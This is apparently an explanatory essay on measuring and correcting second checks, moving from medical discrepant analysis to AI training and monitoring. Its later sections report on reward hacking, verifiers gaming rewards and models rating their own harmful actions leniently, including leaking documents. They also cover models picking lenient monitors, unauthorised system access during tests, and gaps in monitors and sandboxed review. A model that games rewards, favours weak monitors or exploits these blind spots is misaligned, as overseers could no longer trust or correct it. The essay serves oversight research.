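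The same update projects that nearly 3,900 of the model's 6,202 high or critical candidates will be confirmed. This assumes that the 4,450 still waiting for review will be confirmed at the same rate as the 1,752 already reviewed. The firms could test the assumption by reviewing a random 300 of the waiting candidates, which would give the confirmation rate for all 4,450 to within about 6 percentage points.

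### Settling only the disagreements

Labelling is slow, so teams look for flags they can skip. One shortcut is to have an expert review only the cases where two methods disagree. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. They compare a new test with an imperfect older one, send the disagreements to a third test, and count every agreement as correct.

The FDA works through an example with 220 people. The two tests agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. A third test, which is always right in this example, settles the other nine and agrees with the new test on eight. After this correction, the new test seems to classify 219 of 220 people correctly and to detect 45 of 46 who have the disease.

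In fact, 51 people have the disease and the new test detects 44 of them, so its sensitivity is 86%, not 98%. Both tests missed the same six patients and wrongly flagged the same healthy person, and nobody re-examined those seven because the tests agreed. The procedure can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so it would make the new test look better even if a coin flip replaced the third test. *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* (Hadgu, 1996) criticised the method for this upward bias, which remains even with a perfect third test. Miller made a similar criticism in 1998.

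The bias can be very large with a second check. The first pass has already called every flag an error, so the two passes disagree only about the flags the second one drops. The hypothetical check described earlier kept about 38 true flags and 52 false ones. If a team had an expert review only the dropped flags and counted all the kept ones as true, it would calculate a precision of 100% instead of about 42%.

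A subtler bias arises when a team re-examines a test set's answer key only where it differs from the check, and corrects the key when the check was right. Each correction may be justified, but items where the key and the check are both wrong still count as correct answers for the check. The bias is worse if the items are re-examined by a model that shares the check's weaknesses, because it will sometimes agree with the check when the key was right.

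To avoid this, the team also has to label a random sample of the agreements, and the labels have to come from a trustworthy source.

### Using a model as the reference label

A language model can label thousands of flags in an afternoon, but if it makes the same mistakes as the second check, it will mark those mistakes as correct.

Suppose the check that kept 100 true and 50 false flags also rejected 500 flags, 20 of which were real errors. A model then labels all 650 flags as true or false. It repeats half of the check's mistakes and makes no others, so it labels 25 of the 50 false flags true and 10 of the 20 rejected errors false.

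| | Actual value | Value with the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision after the check | 67% | 83% |
| r1 | 83% | 93% |
| r0 | 9.4% | 4.9% |

All three figures make the check look better than it is. A labeller that makes different mistakes can make it look worse than it is, because a good check will often disagree with a bad labeller.

In Kwon's study, a second model rechecked 40 of the first scorer's verdicts and agreed with all of them. Kwon calls this agreement rather than verification, because both models could be wrong about the same claims. Even if they shared no errors, 40 agreements out of 40 would be consistent with a true disagreement rate of about 7%.

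A better way to test a labeller is to give it flags with known answers. Kwon took 12 claims that the scorer had accepted and made each one false with a small change, such as moving the error to a different place in the code. The scorer rejected all 12. It also accepted 11 of 12 unaltered claims and abstained on the other. This is some evidence that it wasn't approving everything, but with only 12 altered claims, its true miss rate for such changes could still be as high as about a quarter. Six of the altered claims had also become statements that the code was correct, so the scorer could have rejected them without reading the code.

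A team can still save work by having a model label every flag and people label only a sample. The FDA describes a similar design for medical tests, in which every patient takes an imperfect test and only some take the best one. For flags, people would label random samples from each of four groups: kept flags the model labeled true, kept flags it labeled false, dropped flags it labeled true, and dropped flags it labeled false. Each human label then represents a known number of flags. If people label 50 of 490 dropped flags that the model labeled false, each real error they find counts as 9.8 errors.

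### Estimating accuracy without any labels

In 1980, Hui and Walter showed how statisticians can sometimes estimate the accuracy of two tests without knowing who has the disease. Such methods are called latent class models because they treat each patient's true status as a hidden, or latent, class. They would be attractive for code review because nobody would have to label anything.

Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, list the method's three assumptions: the tests are used in at least two populations where the disease is not equally common, each test is equally accurate in every population, and the tests err independently.

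Two tests given to two populations provide just enough data to estimate the unknowns. Each population provides three independent numbers: how many people test positive on both tests, on the first only and on the second only. The resulting six numbers are enough to estimate two prevalences, two sensitivities and two specificities. If the tests' errors may be correlated, there are two more unknowns, one covariance for the sick and one for the healthy, and the data no longer determine a unique solution.

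This isn't a technicality. Suppose two passes each review 1,000 functions in project A and 1,000 in project B, with these invented results:

| | Both flag | Only the first flags | Only the second flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 410 | 90 | 90 | 410 |
| Project B | 90 | 90 | 90 | 730 |

One explanation is that 500 functions in project A and 100 in project B contain errors, and that each pass flags 90% of the functions with errors and 10% of those without, with the two passes making mistakes independently. In that case, both passes would flag 90 functions in project B, and 81 of those would contain an error.

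Another explanation is that project B has no errors. If 444 functions in A contain errors, the passes have a specificity of 82%, and their false alarms have a correlation of 0.39, the expected counts are exactly the same. In that case, all 90 functions that both passes flag in B are false alarms. A correlation of 0.39 isn't unusual, since it was 0.48 among healthy people in the Oxford cancer tests.

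No amount of extra data of this kind would show which explanation is right, but labelling a few of the 90 functions would. The FDA warns that different latent class models can fit the data equally well but give very different answers, and recommends reporting a range of results.

The Korean experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* can be used to test the independence assumption, because the errors were planted and therefore known. Claude found 55% of the errors that GPT-5.4 found, but only 37% of all the planted errors. If the two models had worked independently, these percentages would have been about the same.

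Adding a third test can help, but only if the statistical model correctly describes the dependence between the tests. Schoneberg and colleagues warn about a case with two weak, closely related tests and a third that is accurate and independent. A model that assumes all three are independent treats agreement between the related tests as evidence that both are right, so it overestimates their accuracy and underestimates the third's. In code review, this could mean overestimating the accuracy of two passes of one language model and underestimating the accuracy of running the program.

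### Counting cases, not runs

Repeated runs of a check on the same file often give the same result, so three runs on one file provide less information than one run on each of three files.

Kwon compared four code-review set-ups on eight files, each with a planted error, and ran each set-up three times per file. A set-up with two reviewing passes found the planted error in 22 of 24 runs, and one with a single pass found it in 14. The difference has a p-value of 0.017, which most researchers would call significant, but that calculation treats each set-up's 24 runs as independent. Runs of the same set-up on the same file often gave the same result. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and set-up, all three runs found the error or all three missed it.

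When Kwon treated each file as one case, the p-value rose to 0.0625. A simple count gives the same result. The two-pass version did better on five files, worse on none and equally well on three. If only chance were at work, all five differences would go the same way 6.25% of the time. The p-value for another comparison, between a different two-pass version and an outside tool, rose from 0.019 to 0.109.

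Eight files are too few to detect anything but a very large effect, so the result doesn't show that a second pass is useless. Kwon estimates that 12 to 25 files would be needed, and more runs on the same eight wouldn't help. This is a small study by one person testing their own system, so it is more useful as an example of the statistical mistake than as evidence about second checks.

Flags can cluster in the same way. A random sample of 50 from all 500 dropped flags gives a valid limit of 5.8% for that list, even if many of the flags come from the same files. That limit doesn't hold if the labeller instead picks ten files and reads five flags in each to save time.

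The earlier formula for the effective number of votes on a panel gives a rough correction. If the labels of flags in the same file have a correlation of 0.5, the 50 flags give about as much information as 17 independent ones. Even with a clean sample, up to about 16% of the dropped flags could then be real errors, and r1 could be as low as 55%. Clustering also matters for predicting how the check will do on next month's code, because a few unusual files can dominate this month's list.

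Results can also vary between runs of the same prompt. Two of Kwon's set-ups used identical prompts for their first pass, but one found the planted error in 15 of 24 runs and the other in 20. Kwon didn't confirm that the model version and settings were the same, which is another reason to record them with every flag.

A team comparing an old and a new check on the same saved flags needs to label only the flags on which they disagree, as long as the labels are reliable. Suppose the two versions disagree on 40 of the 650 flags, and the labels show that the new one drops six real errors that the old one kept and keeps one that the old one dropped. The new version then loses five more real errors on this list than the old one, whatever the truth about the other 610 flags. Those 40 labels aren't enough to calculate r1 or r0 for either version, so the team still needs fresh random samples of what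 the new version keeps and drops.

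## Using second checks to train and oversee AI systems

AI developers use second checks while training models and while monitoring what those models do. The harm from each kind of mistake depends on how developers use the verdict. A false flag takes up someone's time if a person reads it. It does almost no harm if it only keeps one correct solution out of a large training set, but if the verdict sets a model's reward, a false flag penalizes the model for correct work.

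### Critics that help people judge model output

Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, so a chatbot can be rewarded for an error that a rater misses. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to point out such errors in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and rated critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on those ratings. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

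CriticGPT also invented bugs. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. The researchers could adjust this tradeoff without retraining the model. For each answer, a search compared 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest total of predicted rating and a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus gave longer critiques with more real bugs and more false claims, so it lowered the cutoff for reporting a bug without making CriticGPT better at telling real bugs from false ones.

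Adding a person did improve the trade-off between catching bugs and inventing them. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments. These teams of contractor and model caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. The contractors acted as a second check, and they could run the code and look things up in manuals.

McAleese and colleagues didn't know what balance between false claims and missed bugs would be best for training. A false claim could persuade a rater to mark down a good answer, while a missed bug could leave a bad answer with a high rating. They also ran CriticGPT on training answers that a first rater had called flawless. A person reviewed each answer it flagged, with the critique in view, and in 24% of cases the reported problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly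 low ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and some critiques may have persuaded reviewers to lower ratings more than the problems justified.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the code reviewer that OpenAI later released. The team chose precision over recall because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. In effect, the team applies the break-even rule to each comment.

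The reviewer uses the same underlying model as Codex, the agent that writes much of the code. Authors made changes after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written code and 46% of its comments on code written entirely by Codex. The researchers consider it similarly effective on both. But when they gave it less time to reason, its recall of known bugs fell faster on Codex's code than on human-written code. Blind spots shared by the reviewer and Codex could explain this, as could differences between the two sets of bugs.

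### Checking the flaws that a proof-checker reports

A model that grades proofs can give the right score for an invented reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, faced this problem when training a verifier for mathematical proofs. Experts scored each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The verifier listed the flaws it found and gave its own score, and its reward depended on how close that score was to the experts'.

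Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because one step lacks a justification. A verifier that overlooked this step, invented an error somewhere else and gave the proof 0.5 would earn the full reward. The researchers therefore added a check on the reported flaws:

1. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses, based on whether the reported flaws existed and whether they justified the score.
2. The researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to give the same ratings as the experts.
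3. They trained the verifier further, with the meta-verifier's rating as part of its reward.

The new reward was a product:

reward = correct format × accuracy of the score × meta-verifier's rating

If the meta-verifier gave the analysis in the example a rating of 0, the verifier would earn nothing, even though its score was right.

The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, so some of the rise could come from invented flaws that the meta-verifier wrongly accepts. Expert ratings of a new sample would show how much of the improvement is real.

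Shao and colleagues later used the same check to label new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and a vote among several meta-verifications decided whether to keep each analysis that reported a flaw. If enough analyses with the lowest score were kept, the proof got that score. If no analysis reporting a flaw was kept, the proof was labelled correct. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

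In training, losing a true flag is especially harmful because a flawed proof can enter the training data labelled as correct. Running the first pass many times helps catch flaws that the verifier sometimes detects, but not those it never detects. If one analysis has a 30% chance of reporting a flaw, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten independent analyses will report it.

Expert graders gave the finished system 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. So the method as a whole worked, but the score doesn't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

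### Filtering training data

Developers often have a model write many solutions, keep the ones that pass a filter and train the model on those. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how the filter's mistakes affect training. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write solutions to introductory programming problems and used hidden tests to determine which were correct. They then built training sets with deliberate filtering mistakes. Every set had 944 solutions, with the same number for each problem.

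Replacing a quarter of the training solutions with wrong ones lowered the trained model's success rate on new problems by 1.58 percentage points, and by 2.17 points in a repeat of the experiment. The model trained with wrong solutions also scored 2.57 points lower than one trained on a set where copies of the remaining correct solutions took their place. Hiding three quarters of the available correct solutions and filling the whole training set from the rest lowered the success rate by only 0.03 points (95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.74 to a gain of 0.63).

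In a related experiment, the gain from training was almost exactly proportional to the share of training solutions that were correct. Training on correct solutions alone raised the success rate by 7.39 points. The gain was 3.59 points when half the solutions were correct and 1.89 points when a quarter were.

Each solution that the filter rejects is a flag. A false flag removes a correct solution, which another one can replace, while a missed error puts a wrong solution into the training set. A second check that restores rejected solutions can therefore do harm even if it separates true flags from false ones fairly well. In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 solutions, 250 of them correct. The first pass flags 700 of the 750 wrong solutions and 50 of the correct ones, and the second check keeps 95% of the true flags and 40% of the false ones.

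| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are correct | Precision of the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 200 | 50 | 80% | 93% |
| With second check | 230 | 85 | 73% | 97% |

The second check makes the flags more precise but the training data worse. If the team trains on a fixed number of solutions, and the proportional rule from the experiment holds, the team would lose about half a point by using the second check.

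The second check could still help with problems where the first pass rejects every correct solution. Zhou and colleagues kept the number of solutions per problem the same, so their result doesn't cover the loss of such problems. A team could run the second check only on problems with no accepted solution.

### When the verdict is the reward

In reinforcement learning, a verdict on each of the model's attempts becomes its reward. A false alarm therefore withholds a good example and also pushes the model away from a correct answer.

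Zhou and colleagues tested this with GRPO, a method in which the model tries each problem several times (here, eight) and learns from how each attempt's reward compares with the group's average. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. This happened in 49% of groups when the verdicts were accurate, but in only 14% when the researchers had the checker reject a quarter of the correct attempts. When all eight attempts were right, a single false flag made one look worse than the others, and the model learned to avoid that correct attempt.

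The model's attempts during training earned an average reward of 0.70 with an accurate checker, 0.61 with a checker that rejected a quarter of correct attempts, and 0.63 with one that accepted a quarter of wrong attempts. All three averages are based on accurate verdicts, not the verdicts used in training. On new problems, the model trained with false flags did 1.9 points worse than the one trained with missed errors, but the confidence interval runs from 5.1 points worse to 1.0 point better. The experiment shows that false flags are no longer nearly harmless, but it doesn't establish which mistake does more harm.

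That doesn't quite fit OpenAI's approach. Trębacz and colleagues write that checks used in training can be over-sensitive, because catching as many errors as possible matters more in training. This could be right if false flags are rare or missed bugs are serious. If the false-flag rate is near 25%, a second check would be worth testing, because each false flag it removed would keep training from penalizing a correct attempt.

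### Training one model to solve and to verify

When Shao and colleagues asked their proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They reduced this tendency by basing 24% of the model's reward on the quality of its self-assessment.

*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer figures for this kind of training. It trains a model to answer a maths problem, judge its answer, and try again only if it judges the answer wrong. The model earned separate rewards for correct answers and correct verdicts. The table shows how well Qwen2.5-7B judged its own answers on a set of 500 problems. SCoRe, an earlier method, trains a model to revise its answers without a separate verification step.

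| | Own wrong answers recognised | Own right answers recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.3% | 57.8% |
| After SCoRe | 15.2% | 74.6% |
| After PAG | 76.4% | 94.2% |

Training can therefore improve a model's poor self-checking, but this model started unusually low. Random guessing would give two percentages that add up to 100, and the untrained model's add up to 72. Part of the improvement may just be the model learning to give a usable verdict. Revising the answers that the trained model judged wrong also raised its accuracy only modestly, from 80.3% to 82.3%.

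The verdict and the second attempt had to be rewarded separately. In one variant, rewards from the second attempt also counted towards the verdict that came before it. The verifier then learned to call every answer wrong, because that always led to another attempt. It recognised 100% of wrong answers and 0% of right ones, a failure that would have been missed by tracking only the errors it caught.

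PAG also needs known answers during training. Maths problems have them, but often nobody has a reliable answer key for whether an AI agent's action was acceptable.

### When a model filters alerts about itself

An AI system's monitor raises an alert when it judges that the system did something harmful. Losing a true alert usually does more harm than keeping a false one, because the damage may be irreversible and nobody else may be checking for it. But too many false alerts can also defeat oversight. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that frequent approval requests led some OpenAI staff to pre-approve every command beginning with "python". A second check on alerts is therefore useful, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the model that took the action.

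In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how ten models rate their own actions. They kept the action the same but changed where it appeared. In the baseline, the model saw the action in a fresh context, as material supplied by the user. In the other conditions, the model rated the action in the same response that produced it or in a follow-up turn.

In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests determined whether each patch was correct. The figures below are AUROC values, the chance that a correct patch got a higher rating than an incorrect one.

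| | Rating its own patches | Rating another model's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | |
| Follow-up to the turn with the patch | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same response as the patch | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The ratings rose mostly for incorrect patches, so the models became more lenient and also worse at telling good work from bad. In another setting, a model that had written insecure code because of planted instructions was five times as likely to approve the code when it appeared as the model's own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

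The model's ratings shifted when the action appeared in its own turn. Telling it in a fresh context that it had written the code barely changed them, and more reasoning didn't consistently help. Moving the action and its transcript to a fresh context mostly avoids this effect. These results support using fresh sessions more strongly than the Korean experiment did, but in that experiment the model looked for errors in a document rather than judging an action it had just taken.

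A developer who tested the monitor on another model's patches would have seen no problem, as the right-hand column shows. The tasks were short and artificial, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown.

Khullar and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how the bias could affect a second check on alerts, though they didn't test one. Suppose true and false alerts are as easy to tell apart as the patches were, and the ratings for each follow a bell curve of the same width. A check that kept 10% of false alerts would then keep about 98% of true ones in a fresh context, 76% in a follow-up and 67% in the same response.

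Running the second check in a fresh context doesn't remove mistakes that the model would make again, and models accept more wrong answers from themselves and related models than from unrelated ones. If the first monitor correctly reports that an agent misread its permissions, a copy of the agent doing the second check may misread them the same way and drop the alert.

A model's judgments of itself are also a poor basis for comparing models. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), twelve models judged whether their own claims about users went beyond the evidence. Models that reported fewer such claims tended to make more of them according to an outside judge (a correlation of −0.60, which is uncertain with only twelve models). Within a single model, self-assessment still ranked the claims moderately well. A model's judgments of alerts about itself might therefore help to sort them, but they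 shouldn't be used to decide which alerts to delete or to measure how well the model behaves.

The model being overseen shouldn't choose its checker either. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), most models that could choose between monitors picked the most lenient one, while giving reasons such as efficiency.

### Why a measured rate can get worse after training

If a developer trains a model against a check, the outputs that earn the most reward include good ones and bad ones that the check rates as good.

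Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked this out for a panel of judges that scores K candidate answers, after which the highest average score wins. Mistakes that only one judge makes partly cancel in the average, but mistakes that all the judges share don't. If v is the variance of the average's error, and large errors are no more common than on a bell curve, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most

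√(2 × v × ln K)

on average, leaving aside any bias that is the same for all candidates. In one of their audits, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. Measured in units of one judge's typical error, the limit for such a panel is 1.4 with 4 candidates, 2.1 with 32 and 3.0 with 1,000. For four independent judges and 32 candidates, it would be 1.3.

Disagreement among the judges can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge gives an answer 8 out of 10, the answer could deserve an 8, or it could deserve a 5 because of a flaw they all missed. The scores are the same either way, so only outside evidence, such as a test result or an expert's review, can distinguish the two cases.

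Afrin and Shihab also had a panel of five judges pick from 32 answers that a very weak model wrote to each of 120 school-level maths problems. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems, but the panel picked a correct one for only 10%. The panel still beat a single judge by about 3 percentage points on average, and none of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges' scores was clearly better than a simple average.

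The same kind of selection changes a check's recall when a model learns from outputs that pass. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 outputs contain errors. The first pass and second check together catch 95% of 90 of these errors, but only 10% of the other 10, which are of a kind that misleads both. For simplicity, assume there are no false flags. The developer then trains the model on everything that passes, and the new model produces the same mix of correct outputs and each kind of error as its training data.

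| Per 1,000 outputs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that the checks usually catch | 90 | 5 |
| Errors that the checks usually miss | 10 | 10 |
| Errors that get through | 13.5 | 9 |
| Recall of the checks | 87% | 38% |

The model has improved, and fewer errors get past the checks. But if a team still relied on the old recall figure and saw the checks report about 6 errors per 1,000 outputs, it would conclude that the checks had missed about one, when they had actually missed 9.

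Reinforcement learning could make this worse than simple imitation does. If flawed outputs of the hard kind are easier to produce than correct ones and earn the same reward, the model may learn to produce more of the flawed ones. Afrin and Shihab's guarantees don't cover training in which the model and its evaluators keep changing together, so we can't use them to predict how far this would go.

Trębacz and colleagues watch for this at OpenAI by comparing how often the reviewer's comments are useful on Codex's code and on human code, though they acknowledge that no clean direct measure exists. A fall in useful comments on Codex's code could mean that the code has improved or that the reviewer has stopped catching its errors. To tell which, a team can have people or tests examine a new sample after each round of training, including outputs that passed, and keep at least one evaluator out of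 training.

### The first pass limits what oversight can catch

OpenAI's Auto-review is a second check on the actions of coding agents. An agent can work freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but a separate reviewer agent must approve any action that goes outside it. Each request to act outside the sandbox is in effect a flag, which the reviewer drops by approving the action. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. On invented cases in which an agent overstepped its task, the reviewer denied 90.3%.

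That figure covers only actions that reach the reviewer. If 60% of harmful actions crossed the boundary, the system would stop 0.6 × 0.903, or 54%, of all harmful actions. A perfect reviewer would stop 60%. The existing reviewer would stop 72% if the boundary were redrawn so that 80% of harmful actions crossed it. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review doesn't protect against a scheming model, partly because it doesn't check what happens inside the sandbox.

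Anthropic ran into this limit in 2026 when it searched for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, from sessions that also had internet access, so reviewing the 141,000 more carefully could not have found it.

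Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but it is consistent with a true recall as low as 47%. Sampling the other 472 million transcripts wouldn't help much with events this rare. Even if 3,000 random transcripts contained no incident, up to one in 1,000 of the rest, or about 470,000 transcripts, could still contain one. Planting realistic test incidents and counting how many the first scan flags would be more informative.

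Adding more monitors to the first pass raises the share of real cases a second check can confirm only if the monitors catch different cases. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested five monitor set-ups that read a model's written reasoning for signs that a hint had influenced its answer. When the influence was implicit, each set-up detected 4% to 23% of cases in one setting and 14% to 20% in another. Counting a case as detected if any of the five caught it raised the detection rates to only 27% and 21%. A perfect second check on those alerts would still miss nearly three quarters of the cases in the first setting and four fifths in the second.

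### Dropped alerts that should still reach a person

A person can't read every dropped alert without losing the benefit of the second check. For the 720 requests in OpenAI's sample, that would mean reading 713 approvals. But some kinds of dropped alert are worth a person's time:

- **Possible severe or irreversible harm.** A single miss can outweigh thousands of false alerts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, with no second check in between.
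- **Alerts dropped only by the overseen model or a close relative.** If a log or a test also shows that the alert is false, a person needn't repeat the work.
- **Alerts without a real verdict.** The check may have timed out, lacked the relevant files or answered "unknown".
- **A random sample of everything else.** The team should draw a new one after each round of training, when the check may start to lose more true alerts.

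If 20 of the 713 approvals fell into the first three groups, a person who read those and a random 5% of the rest would read about 55 alerts.
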